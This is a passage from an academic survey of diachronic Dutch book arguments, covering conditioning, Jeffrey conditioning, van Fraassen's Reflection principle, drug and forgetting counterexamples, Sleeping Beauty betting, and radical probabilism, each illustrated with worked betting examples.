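Tickets 1 and 2 together make a conditional ticket on A given E. The agent pays 80 cents for the pair. If E is false, it gets its 80 cents back, and if E is true, it holds a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The later sale cancels that ticket, and the agent receives only 60 cents for it. With these trades alone, the agent would lose 20 cents if E is true and break even otherwise.

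Ticket 3 earns the agent 10 cents if E is true and costs it 10 cents if E is false, so the agent ends up 10 cents down overall in either case. According to the general formula in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments* (Skyrms 1993), the agent loses the difference between its present credence in A given E and its planned credence in A after learning E, multiplied by its present credence in E. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 cents.

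If the agent planned to move up to 0.9 instead, the bookie would buy tickets 1 and 2 from it and, after a forecast of rain, sell it a ticket on A for 90 cents. He would still sell it a side bet on E that costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if E is true. The agent would lose 5 cents in every case.

The conditional ticket need not cost anything at the start. Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* gives the example of an agent that is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land. The agent buys a $100 ticket on the landing for $30 and sells a $75 ticket on the launch for $30. If the rover doesn't launch, nobody owes anything. If it does, the agent has in effect paid $75 for a $100 ticket on the landing. If the agent is then only 50% confident of a landing, it will sell a $100 ticket on it for $50 and lose $25 whether or not the rover lands.

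### Why conditioning is safe

Skyrms proved the converse in 1987. If an agent's prices satisfy the probability axioms and it plans to condition, no Dutch strategy works against it. The proof resembles the one for bets made at a single time. Suppose the bookie will sell a $1 ticket on A only if the agent learns E. The agent will price the ticket at *q*, its present credence in A given E, so by its present credences it expects neither to gain nor to lose on the later trade. Adding such offers to today's bets leaves the whole plan's expected gain at zero, so the plan cannot lose money in every outcome.

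This reasoning assumes that the agent will learn E exactly when E is true. More generally, the possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and the agent must learn the true one. The proof also adds up expected gains over the possible pieces of evidence, which is valid if there are finitely many. Dubins's agent updates by conditioning and still loses 50 cents, because the screen can show infinitely many numbers and the agent's credences are not countably additive.

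### The plan and the bookie's knowledge of it

The bookie has to know the agent's plan. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, lists among Lewis's assumptions that the bookie knows in advance whether the planned credence is above or below the conditional one, which determines whether he sells or buys the opening tickets. He also needs some idea of the size of the gap to choose a side bet small enough to leave him a profit. This gives him no unfair advantage, since the agent knows its own plan.

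If the agent has no plan, the strategy fails. Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that a bookie cannot guarantee a profit just because the agent's credence in A after learning E differs from its earlier credence in A given E. Suppose the bookie sells the three opening tickets to an agent that has not decided how it will respond to the forecast. If the agent's new credence in A is 0.6, he makes 10 cents. If it is 0.9, he must pay 90 cents to cancel the ticket on A and loses 20 cents overall. Vineberg notes that the strategy can sometimes work without a firm commitment from the agent. If the agent has a definite credence that it will depart from conditioning in a particular way, the bookie can add a side bet that he wins if it does something else. But the argument gives the agent no reason to have such a credence.

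An agent that does have a plan might foresee the loss and refuse the opening tickets. Maher raised this objection in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), and Skyrms replied that the classical arguments contain no formal mistake. But the plan can harm even an agent with foresight, as a variant of the Upfront Money Pump shows. Suppose the agent already owns the ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true. The bookie announces that he will offer 61 cents for it if the forecast is for rain. The agent knows that it will accept, because it will then value the ticket at 60 cents. By its present credences, though, the ticket would be worth 80 cents in that case. It therefore sees a ½ chance of losing 19 cents, and it will pay the bookie up to 9.5 cents today to withdraw the offer, even though it could keep the ticket for free by turning him down tomorrow.

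### Uncertain evidence and false evidence

Experience does not always make an agent certain of anything. Suppose the agent half-hears the forecast through a wall, and its credence that the forecast was for rain rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, known as Jeffrey conditioning or probability kinematics. If experience shifts an agent's credences over a partition E₁, …, Eₙ, its new credence in any A should be

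P_new(A) = P(A | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + … + P(A | Eₙ) × P_new(Eₙ).

If the agent's credence in rain is 0.8 given a rain forecast and 0.2 given any other forecast, its new credence in rain should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the new credence in one of the Eᵢ is 1. The rule requires the agent to keep its credence in A given each Eᵢ unchanged.

Armendt, in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980), showed that an agent whose updating rule conflicts with Jeffrey's is open to a Dutch strategy by a bookie who knows no more than the agent. This construction requires the agent to have credences about which shift it will undergo. Skyrms avoided this requirement by adding a second stage, in which the agent learns for certain which of the Eᵢ is true. Suppose the agent's credence in rain given a rain forecast is 0.8, and it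 plans to lower this to 0.6 after half-hearing the forecast, which it will later read in print. If it conditions on what it reads, its credence in rain after a rain forecast will be 0.6, and the bookie can use the same tickets as before. If it plans not to condition on what it reads, the bookie can use the Lewis–Teller strategy at that stage. Skyrms also proved that an agent that follows Jeffrey's rule is safe in this two-stage setting.

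As Gallow observes, Skyrms's argument needs a further premise, that a plan is faulty if it would lose money were the second stage to follow, even if that stage never follows. This is plausible if we take the loss as a sign of a fault in the plan, but harder to defend if the loss is supposed to be the fault itself. Jeffrey did not regard the rule as a strict requirement, and he allowed that an experience might also change the conditional credences.

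Evidence can also be false. If the agent and the bookie both mishear the forecast and become certain that it was for rain, the bookie will buy the ticket on A when he should have done nothing. Ticket 2 pays the agent 80 cents and ticket 3 pays nothing. If it doesn't rain, the agent also keeps the 60 cents and ends up 50 cents ahead. So the original strategy does not guarantee a loss once such mistakes are possible.

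Rescorla repairs it by changing the final trade. Whatever the two of them come to believe about the forecast, the bookie buys a conditional ticket on A given E from the agent for 60 cents. If the agent is certain of E, that is its fair price. If it is certain that E is false, it expects to refund the money, so the price doesn't matter to it. The agent has bought a conditional ticket for 80 cents and sold the same one for 60. If E is true, it loses 20 cents on the pair, and if E is false, both sellers refund the price. With the side bet, it again loses 10 cents in every case. The converse still holds. A strategy that makes the agent lose money even when its evidence is false must also make it lose money whenever its evidence is true, and Skyrms had already shown that no strategy can do that to an agent that conditions.

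### When the possible pieces of evidence overlap

An agent that conditions is no longer safe from a sure loss if two of the things it might learn can both be true. Gallow imagines a psychologist's room containing one of three objects, which are a green cube, a green sphere and a blue sphere. Visitors will either see the object's color with its shape hidden or feel its shape in the dark. A truthful friend tells the agent that it will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere. Suppose the agent gives each object a credence of 1/3.

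If the agent learns that the object is green, it rules out the blue sphere, and if it learns that the object is a sphere, it rules out the green cube. Either way, conditioning raises its credence in the green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2. So the bookie buys a $1 ticket on the green sphere from the agent for a third of a dollar before the agent learns either fact, and sells it back for half a dollar afterward. The agent loses a sixth of a dollar whatever the object is, and the bookie doesn't need to know what the agent learned. Skyrms's proof does not apply because the agent may fail to learn that the object is green even when it is.

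One could reply that the agent has ignored some of its evidence, because anyone who goes into the room can tell whether the lights are on, and so whether they have learned the colour or the shape. Suppose that a lit room and a dark room are equally likely, whichever object is inside. The agent then had probability 1/3 of finding a green cube or a blue sphere and learning the one fact its friend's remark allows in each case. The friend's remark also implies that a green cube must be in a lit room and a blue sphere in a dark one.

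Only a green sphere could be in either. So after hearing the remark, an agent that gives each object a credence of 1/3 should expect to learn "green" with probability 1/3 + 1/6, or 1/2. The probability that the object is a green sphere and the agent learns "green" is 1/6. Its credence in the green sphere, given that it learned "green", is therefore (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3, the same as before. An agent that conditions on the fact that it learned "green" leaves its price unchanged, and the bookie makes nothing.

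Hild and Schoenfield recommend this rule in general, but it requires agents to respond to exactly what their evidence is. Gallow doubts that they always know this. In an example he takes from Timothy Williamson, you glimpse the hand of a distant, unmarked clock and learn that it lies within some interval. You also know that your eyesight is too poor for the interval to end exactly where the hand is. If you knew which interval you had learned, you could rule out its endpoints, so you would have learned more than that interval. If Williamson is right, agents with imperfect senses can't always turn their evidence into a partition by reflecting on it.

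Gallow also uses the room to argue that the Dutch strategy cannot support conditioning as a universal rule. Suppose three visitors each have credence 1/3 in each object. The first knows she will learn the colour, and the second knows he will learn the shape. Each one's possible evidence forms a partition, so to avoid a Dutch strategy the first must condition if she learns "green", and the second must condition if he learns "sphere". The third will learn either "green" or "sphere". If the right response to evidence depends only on earlier credences and the evidence itself, the third must respond to "green" as the first does and to "sphere" as the second does, and will lose a sixth of a dollar. So either the right response also depends on what one might have learned instead, or a rational agent can be open to a Dutch strategy. Jeffrey conditioning faces the same difficulty when the possible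 shifts favour overlapping propositions.

The same updating rule, applied to the same credences, can therefore be safe in one learning situation and lose money in another, so a definition of exploitability has to specify the situation as well as the rule.

### Evidence with prior probability zero

Conditioning on E divides by P(E), so it is undefined when the agent had given E probability zero. The Lewis–Teller strategy also fails in this case, because its profit is proportional to P(E). Such evidence is routine in scientific models. If a thermometer shows temperatures with infinite precision, nearly every reading has probability zero under standard probability theory, yet one of them will appear.

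Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, extends both results to many cases of this kind, assuming that credences are countably additive. He uses Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability, which constrains the whole plan instead of the response to each reading separately. Write P(A | *x*) for the credence in A that the agent plans to have after reading *x*. For every set of readings G that the agent can recognize, the plan must satisfy

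P(A and G) = ∫_G P(A | *x*) dP(*x*).

In words, the planned credences in A, weighted by the present probabilities of the readings in G, must add up to the present credence in "A and G". The planned credences must also satisfy the probability axioms and depend only on what the agent learns. Rescorla proves that a plan is safe from Dutch strategies exactly when it meets these conditions.

If the integral is smaller than P(A and G), the bookie can guarantee that the agent loses money. Today he sells the agent a ticket on "A and G" and buys from it a contract to pay him, if the reading falls in G, whatever price the agent then posts for a ticket on A. If the reading does fall in G, he buys a ticket on A from the agent at that price. The agent's fair price for the contract is the integral, which is less than it paid for its ticket. All the later payments cancel, so the agent loses the difference.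 In the forecast example, the agent pays 40 cents for the ticket on "A and E" and receives 30 cents for a contract to pay 60 cents if E is true, so it loses the same 10 cents as before.

A single reading with probability zero contributes nothing to the integral, so the condition constrains the agent's plans for ranges of readings but allows almost any plan for just one. For example, an agent could meet the condition while planning to become certain of rain if the thermometer shows exactly 20 degrees, even if that would be unreasonable given its plans for nearby readings.

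### Two times or two people

Christensen doubts that a sure loss across time reveals any inconsistency, because two people who disagree can jointly suffer the same kind of loss. Easwaran and Stern quote his example from 1991, in which he has credence 0.25 in rain and his wife has 0.5. A bookie bets Christensen that it will rain, staking $1 against his $3, and bets his wife that it won't, staking $2 against her $2. If it rains, Christensen loses $3 and his wife wins $2. If it doesn't, he wins $1 and she loses $2. The couple lose $1 either way, but each accepted a bet that was fair by their own credence, and spouses don't have to share the same credence in rain. Christensen sees no more reason why a person's earlier and later credences should agree.

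Easwaran and Stern accept that there is no general duty to be coherent over time. In their view, a Dutch book matters to a group of people, or to one person's successive selves, to the extent that the members share something they value and can coordinate their actions to pursue it. One person's successive selves usually meet both conditions much better than different people do. But a couple with a joint bank account may have good reason to coordinate their bets, and some of a person's successive selves may have little reason to. Fuchs and Schack go further and say that the couple should aim for coherence. The sure loss alerts them to a problem, which they can solve by debating until one gives way or both compromise.

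These replies explain when disagreement costs money, but they don't show that either party has made a mistake. The couple could also protect their money by agreeing that only one of them will bet, without changing their opinions.

The comparison works less well against an agent with a plan. Christensen does not choose his wife's credence and need not approve of it. The agent in the forecast example has chosen today how it will price rain after a rain forecast, and that price conflicts with the one it now gives to a conditional ticket. A closer parallel would be a husband who tells his wife what odds to accept with their money tomorrow, and gives her odds he considers wrong. Vineberg similarly treats an updating plan as part of the agent's present state, so the plan can be in tension with the agent's present conditional credences. But she thinks this is less like an inconsistency than violating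 the probability axioms is, because the 0.6 is the agent's future credence, not its present one. Adopting such a plan is also not always irrational, since someone might be rewarded for announcing it.

Suppose another agent plans to condition and buys the same three tickets before the forecast. After hearing that rain is likely, it reconsiders and settles on 0.6. It sells the ticket on A for 60 cents and loses 10 cents, just as the first agent did. But no Dutch strategy existed against it, because the bookie could not have known that it would change its mind. The definition counts the first agent's plan as a defect, but not the second agent's change of mind.

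This verdict is right in at least some cases. Fuchs and Schack imagine a physicist who measures 4,000 photons, recording each result as a zero or a one. His original credences don't depend on the order of the results, and about half of them are zeros, so if he conditions, he will bet at nearly even odds on the next one. Then he notices that his results match the first 4,000 binary digits of π. He becomes 99% confident that the next result will match the next digit, although he had made no plan for this possibility.

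## When the bookie's advantage is information: forgetting, drugs and Sleeping Beauty

The physicist did not foresee his change of mind, but sometimes an agent can foresee that its credences will change for the worse. A bookie can then arrange a sure loss for the agent, even though it seems to be doing the best it can with its evidence.

### Reflection

In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called Reflection. If P₀ gives an agent's present credences and P₁ its credences at some later time, Reflection requires that

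P₀(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r*.

In words, the agent's present credence in A, given that its later credence in A will be *r*, should be *r*. Its present credence must therefore equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. If it thinks its credence is equally likely to become 0.6 or 0.2, its credence now should be 0.4.

Van Fraassen's strategy against agents that violate Reflection is the Lewis–Teller strategy with "my later credence in A will be *r*" in place of the evidence E. To see it at work, take a drug that Christensen invented for the purpose. LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, and does nothing else. Suppose an agent thinks there is a ½ chance that its drink contained LSQ, which takes an hour to act. To keep the numbers simple, say that its credence that it can fly is 0.01, whatever was in the drink. The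 bookie makes two trades at once:

1. He buys a $1 conditional ticket on flying from the agent for 1 cent. The agent refunds the cent unless its credence in flying rises to 0.99.
2. He sells the agent, for 49 cents, a ticket that pays 98 cents if its credence in flying rises to 0.99.

An hour later, if the agent prices flying at 99 cents, he sells it a $1 ticket on flying.

| | Drink contained LSQ | Drink did not contain LSQ |
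|---|---|---|
| Agent receives for the conditional ticket | +0.01 | 0 (refunded) |
| Agent pays for the ticket on its own credence | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Agent collects on that ticket | +0.98 | 0 |
| Agent pays for the later ticket on flying | −0.99 | no trade |
| Net result | −0.49 | −0.49 |

If the drink contained LSQ, the agent has sold one ticket on being able to fly and bought another, so the payouts cancel whether or not it can fly.

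### Two blameless losers

The agent loses 49 cents because its credence in flying, given that it will become 99% confident, is 0.01 instead of 0.99. But 0.01 is the right credence, because a drug that changes people's opinions about flying is no evidence that they can fly. Vineberg points out that obeying Reflection here would mean ignoring evidence that one's future beliefs are unreliable.

Talbott's counterexample to Reflection uses ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. A woman had spaghetti for dinner last night and is 99% sure of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so she expects that in a year, having forgotten this dinner, she will have credence 0.1 that it was spaghetti. Reflection requires her to lower her credence to 0.1 today. If she doesn't, a bookie can sell her a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if she had spaghetti last night, buy it back in a year for 10 cents,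 and make 89 cents whatever she ate.

Fuchs and Schack defend Reflection against such cases by treating it as a way to detect incoherence, which leaves open what to do about it. In their example, a man who expects to get drunk tonight thinks he would have a 1% chance of causing an accident if he drove home drunk, but expects to put the chance at one in a million once he is drunk. Instead of adopting the drunken estimate now, he can decide to stay sober or give his car keys to a friend. This is good advice, but handing over the keys doesn't change any of his credences. It protects him from acting on a bad opinion he expects to have later, without giving him any reason to think something is wrong with his current opinion.

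### What the bookie may know

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock proposed that an agent's loss to a Dutch book is not a sign of irrationality if the bookie needs information that the agent doesn't have. Gustafsson places much the same restriction on money pumps.

This resolves the spaghetti case, because the bookie's strategy works only if he remembers something that the woman doesn't. When the year is up, he has to know to buy the ticket rather than sell it. If he has forgotten both the dinner and the first trade as thoroughly as she has, he has no reason to do either. If he has kept a receipt and she sees it, she will learn that she once paid 99 cents for the ticket, conclude that she must have eaten spaghetti, and refuse to sell for 10 cents.

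The rule doesn't help with LSQ, as Hitchcock acknowledges. The drug doesn't affect memory, so an hour later the agent may remember the drink, know what LSQ does and know what the bookie is doing. It still pays 99 cents, because the drug has changed how the agent interprets this information. The bookie has no information that the agent lacks, so the book passes Hitchcock's test, even though the agent was right to violate Reflection.

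Vineberg raises a further objection, about someone who violates the probability axioms because she has failed to recognize a complicated logical truth. A bookie would need to know more logic than she does to exploit her, so by Hitchcock's rule the book doesn't count. Yet Hitchcock agrees with Christensen that the trouble with violating the axioms is inconsistency, and whether beliefs are inconsistent doesn't depend on what anybody knows. The rule makes better sense as a condition on exploiting someone fairly than as a test for inconsistent beliefs.

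### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, accepts that agents who violate Reflection are open to a Dutch book but denies that all Dutch books reveal the same fault. Briggs's test is to check how the agent's actual bets would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has other credences and would have bet differently. If the bets lose in all of them, the agent is incoherent. If they lose only in worlds where the agent's credences support making those bets, the agent may only be self-doubting, meaning that it suspects itself of incoherence. This suspicion is not contradictory, since people can be incoherent.

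Suppose the drink was plain water. The agent has then made only the first two trades, and has lost 49 cents on the second. If the drink had contained LSQ and the agent couldn't fly, those two trades would have earned it 50 cents. It would then have lost that money by buying the third ticket, but it never actually bought that ticket. So the book shows only that the agent doubted itself. If the drink did contain LSQ, the agent makes all three trades, which together lose money in every possible world. By then the drug has also made it depart from conditioning. Briggs counts that departure as real incoherence, but on this account there was nothing wrong with the agent's earlier worry about the drink.

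Briggs keeps a qualified version of Reflection, which binds an agent only if it is certain that it will condition and that its evidence will be true. For an agent that knows its own credences and whose possible pieces of evidence form a partition, this version follows from the probability axioms. Other agents should correct for the error they expect:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − D,

where D is the amount by which the agent expects *r* to exceed the credence that conditioning on true evidence would give it. For LSQ, D is 0.98.

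The correction is smaller in an example of Maher's. You are 90% confident that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you think he will guess if he doesn't know. You also know he is so eloquent that you will end up certain of whatever he tells you. Your present credence in heads, given that he will convince you of heads, should be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so D is 0.05. A bookie can buy conditional tickets from you at 95 cents and sell them back for a dollar after Persi has spoken. You may still reasonably decide to listen to him and accept being exploitable, because otherwise you would know less.

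Briggs still faults some agents whose current confidence differs from the confidence they expect to have later. In one example, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, for good reasons. If she expects to get true evidence against her hypothesis and to respond to it properly, she should lower her confidence today.

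Mahtani objects that the test mistakes some cases of self-doubt for incoherence. She would call an agent incoherent only if the bets lose under every interpretation of the claims they are about. By that standard, agents who violate Reflection are not incoherent, but it is unclear whether there is still a good Dutch book argument for conditioning. Pust replies that on a better account of logical form, these agents still count as incoherent. Pettigrew notes that Reflection concerns credences held at one time, while the strategy involves bets at two, and he attributes the loss to the departure from conditioning. Vineberg, who reports these exchanges, suspects that all such distinctions miss something, because credences that lead to a sure loss are to some extent a defective guide to action. That may be so, but an agent that obeyed Reflection after taking LSQ would have a much worse guide, since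 it would be confident that it could fly and might step out of a window.

### Agents unsure of their own credences

The agents so far have known their own credences, but Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, consider one who may not. Today she has credence ½ that a fair coin will land heads. Tomorrow she will be certain of heads if it lands heads, and will still have credence ½ in heads if it lands tails. Her expected later credence in heads is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, which violates Reflection.

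It seems she could easily fix this by concluding that the coin landed tails if she finds tomorrow that she is unsure. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents who fail to do so. The unstable agent knows she is unsure, but explains it by a possibility she ruled out the day before, that the coin landed heads and she failed to register it. The non-introspective agent cannot tell that she is unsure. After tails, she gives probability ½ to the coin having landed heads and to her being certain that it did.

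Whether a bookie can exploit them depends on what he is allowed to respond to.

| Version of the betting | What the bookie can respond to | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sportsbook | The prices she posts | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her own prices |
| Offered bets | Whether she accepts each offer | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her own answers |
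| Fixed options | Nothing, since he settles every offer today | Sure loss | Safe |

In the sportsbook version, the bookie buys a heads ticket from her today for 50 cents. If her price tomorrow is $1, he keeps the ticket and collects $1. If it is still 50 cents, he sells her two heads tickets for $1 in total. They are worthless, because she posts that price only after tails. She loses 50 cents either way. The bookie works out how the coin landed from her price, and she could have done the same. But if the non-introspective agent notices that she is about to post 50 cents, she will become certain of tails and no longer violate Reflection.

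In the offered-bets version, she only accepts or refuses the bookie's offers, without posting prices. The bookie buys ten heads tickets from her for $5 and the next day offers to sell one back for 99 cents. If she accepts, the coin landed heads, and he collects $9 on the other nine, so she loses $4.99 overall. If she refuses, it landed tails, and he sells her twenty heads tickets for $10, so she loses $5 overall. Here too, the non-introspective agent can avoid the loss by learning from her own refusal, but doing so again removes her violation.

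A bookie with fixed options, who must decide today what to offer on both days, can still exploit the unstable agent. Today he offers a bet that wins her $2 if the coin lands tails, loses her $1 if it lands heads and she registers it, and loses her $100 if it lands heads and she doesn't. She accepts because she is certain that she won't fail to register heads. Tomorrow's bet loses her $3 on tails, wins her $7 on unregistered heads, and is void if she registers heads. After tails, she thinks tails and unregistered heads are equally likely, so she accepts again. She loses $1 overall if the coin lands tails or she registers heads, and would lose $93 in the case she had ruled out.

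No fixed plan guarantees the bookie a profit from the non-introspective agent. If she would accept a bet scheduled for tomorrow however the coin landed, the bet must at least break even on average at even odds. If she would accept it only after heads, when she is certain of heads, it doesn't lose on heads. If she would accept it only after tails, it must win on tails. So by her present credences, every scheduled bet has an expected gain of at least zero, and no set of them can guarantee a loss.

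The first two versions depend on an assumption that Dutch book arguments usually leave unstated, that the agent is known to act reliably on her credences. If she is, she can learn exactly what her credences are from how she acts. Either she uses this evidence, and her violation of Reflection disappears as soon as she does anything revealing, or she ignores it and can be exploited. Zollman and Dorst think this explains why the two sides have talked past each other. People who defend such violations usually picture minds as noisy, so that someone with credence 0.4 in a proposition might still take an even bet on it. If she knows this about herself, she can't infer her credence from taking the bet, and her uncertainty can last.

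Noise also complicates the definition of a Dutch book. If the coin bettor's choices were noisy, it would sometimes refuse to sell one of its two tickets, so it would no longer be sure to lose, even though its credences would be just as incoherent. Zollman and Dorst suggest judging a noisy agent as if she acted on her underlying credences without noise. They leave open how much the bookie may then learn from her actions. Their general rule is that the bookie should have the same evidence and cognitive limits as the agent, including her computational limits.

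The non-introspective agent could also satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin when it lands heads and staying at ½ whatever happens. By her current credences, this would be no better in any decision she might face and worse in some. If she can't learn from her own actions, she must either ignore information or be open to some Dutch books, and it isn't obvious that she should ignore the information.

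### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

Halfers answer ½. They argue that Beauty had credence ½ on Sunday, knew that she would wake up, and so learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes. Thirders answer ⅓, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Adam Elga defended ⅓ in 2000, David Lewis defended ½ in 2001, and philosophers are still divided.

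A thirder violates Reflection, since on Sunday her credence in heads is 1/2 and she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday. In Hitchcock's corresponding Dutch book, the bookie sells her a ticket on Sunday for 15 that pays 30 on heads. On Monday he sells her one for 20 that pays 30 on tails, a fair price at her new credence of 2/3 in tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket on heads | +15 | −15 |
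| Monday ticket on tails | −20 | +10 |
| Net result | −5 | −5 |

The bookie has to know it is Monday. If he sold the second ticket at every waking, Beauty would buy it twice after tails and finish 5 ahead. He also has to hide his plan from her. If she knew he made the offer only on Mondays, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, her credence in heads would go back to ½, and she would refuse to pay 20. This book therefore doesn't count against the thirder under Hitchcock's rule.

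His book against the halfer doesn't need this secrecy. On Sunday the bookie sells her a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on tails. He then goes through the experiment with her, sleeping and forgetting when she does, and each time they wake he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 on heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday ticket on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday ticket on heads | no waking | −10 |
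| Net result | −5 | −5 |

Hitchcock concludes that Beauty should be a thirder. Vineberg is not convinced, and cites Bradley and Leitgeb, who argue that reasonable credences and reasonable betting odds can differ in this situation. The bookie doesn't know what day it is, but the experiment gives him an extra bet exactly when Beauty is sure to lose it. If a casino doubled your stake on a fair coin whenever you were going to lose, you would refuse even odds without changing your opinion of the coin. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, disagrees that credences and odds differ here, but he too denies that being open to the Dutch book makes a halfer irrational.

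### The same credences, different decisions

Whether a halfer buys those tickets also depends on how she makes decisions. A causal decision theorist judges an action by what it would cause, while an evidential decision theorist judges it by what she should expect on learning that she had done it. If Beauty is an evidential decision theorist, she reasons that if she buys the ticket now, she almost certainly buys it at any other waking too. She would then lose 20 on tails and gain only 10 on heads, so she refuses even with credence ½ in heads. Draper and Pust made this point against Hitchcock in 2008. Briggs argues that evidential decision theorists should be halfers and causal decision theorists thirders. In a proof published in 2010, Briggs shows that both combinations are safe from Dutch books, provided that all of Beauty's wakings look the same to her.

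Conitzer's (2015) *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* drops that proviso. In his version, Beauty wakes on both days and on Tuesday has forgotten Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's color. Before the experiment, the bookie sells Beauty a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

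| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Ticket in Monday's room | −24 | +9 |
| Ticket in Tuesday's room | no offer | +9 |
| Net result | −2 | −2 |

The bookie needs to know only the color of the room, which Beauty can also see. If it is white, three cases are equally likely: it is Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A causal decision theorist values the ticket at 2/3 of 33, or 22, and won't pay 24. An evidential decision theorist takes her choice in the white room as evidence of what she does in the black one, because the two situations are symmetric. She expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and to lose 24 with probability 1/3, an average gain of 4, so she buys. Conitzer attributes the evidential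 decision theorist's mistake to a biased sample. Seeing a white room rules out the sequence of black followed by grey, which is the only one in which buying in a black room would have lost her money.

The argument fails if her choice in one room is no evidence about her choice in the other. If it succeeds, it applies to halfers and thirders alike, since they agree about the credences in this case. The fault must then lie in how she uses her credences to make choices.

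In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz changes the decision rule in another way. He argues that nobody should accept Hitchcock's bets without considering how much of their wealth is at stake, because a long run of nearly fair bets of a fixed size will very probably bankrupt them. His Beauty stakes fractions of her wealth and accepts a bet only if it would make her wealth grow in the long run. If she can choose her own stakes at even odds, she bets nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at each waking. She gets the same plan whether she calculates it on Sunday with credence 1/2 in heads or at a waking with credence 1/3.

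The experimenter may then choose the bets, but must fix them beforehand and make the same offer at every waking. Let H and T be the factors by which Sunday's bet multiplies her wealth on heads and on tails, and let *h* and *t* be the factors for the bet at each waking. A thirder accepts Sunday's bet only if HT is greater than 1, and the waking bet only if *ht*² is greater than 1. Together, the bets multiply her wealth by H*h* on heads and T*t*² on tails. The product of these factors is HT × *ht*², which is greater than 1, so they can't both be less than 1, and no sure loss is possible.

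A halfer accepts the waking bet whenever *ht* is greater than 1, so she can be led into a sure loss. For example, she will take a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs her 35% of it on heads, and then, at each waking, a bet that adds 50% on heads and takes away 32% on tails. If she starts with $100, she ends with $97.50 after heads and $92.48 after tails.

The thirder's safety depends on every waking bringing the same offer. Suppose the experimenter could make the second offer on Monday only, without telling her. Starting with $100, she would accept a Sunday bet that raises her money by 50% on heads and cuts it by 30% on tails, and then a Monday bet that cuts it by 40% on heads and raises it by 30% on tails. She would end with $90 after heads and $91 after tails.

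## Changing one's mind without a rule: losses that no Dutch strategy detects

Some agents, like the one that suspected LSQ in its drink, are open to a sure loss although they have done nothing wrong. Agents that are safe from a sure loss can still lose heavily. These include an agent whose prices rise and fall for no good reason, if nobody can predict the changes, and an agent that conditions faithfully on the wrong hypotheses. To detect such losses, a definition has to be based on how much a bettor can win while risking only a little, rather than on whether the bettor is certain to profit.

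### Radical probabilism

C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis) held that there is "no probability without certainty". On his view, we must update by conditioning on evidence we are certain of. Richard Jeffrey replied that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots" (quoted in Huttegger 2017, *Radical Probabilism*). Jeffrey conditioning was one alternative, but he did not mean it to be the only one. Someone may think harder about old evidence, notice something she can't put into words, or come up with a new theory. Her credences then change, though there may be no proposition she conditioned on and no rule she could have stated beforehand. Jeffrey's radical probabilism allows for all such changes.

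In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) uses a theorem from finance to work out what coherence still requires. Suppose that today an apple costs $1 and an orange costs $3, and that tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can sell one orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples, and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow he will need to sell at most one apple to buy the orange he owes, so he is sure to end up with the dollar and at least one apple. This works because an orange costs three times as much as an apple today but will cost no more than an apple tomorrow. In general, a trader can make a riskless profit exactly when today's list of prices is not a sum of tomorrow's possible lists, each multiplied by a nonnegative number.

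For tickets bought with cash, this means that today's price must be an average of tomorrow's possible prices. If a ticket might cost 10 cents or 90 cents tomorrow, any price between the two is coherent today. The requirement limits which prices the agent might post tomorrow, but not which of those it actually posts. A bookie who sees a price jump from 40 cents to 90 cents can't call the agent incoherent if the price might equally have dropped. The only suspicious jump is from zero to a positive price, because anyone who took the ticket for free had nothing to lose and now owns something of value.

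An agent that also posts prices for tickets on its own future prices must satisfy Reflection, but it can still adopt any of the credences it thought it might have.

### A respectable explanation for any forecasts

Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, proves that this freedom extends to whole sequences of revisions. His main example is a weather forecaster. On the morning of each day *n*, up to a last day N, the forecaster announces a probability distribution P_*n* over all possible sequences of wet and dry days from then on. Every sequence has positive probability. Later, everyone learns whether it rained that day.

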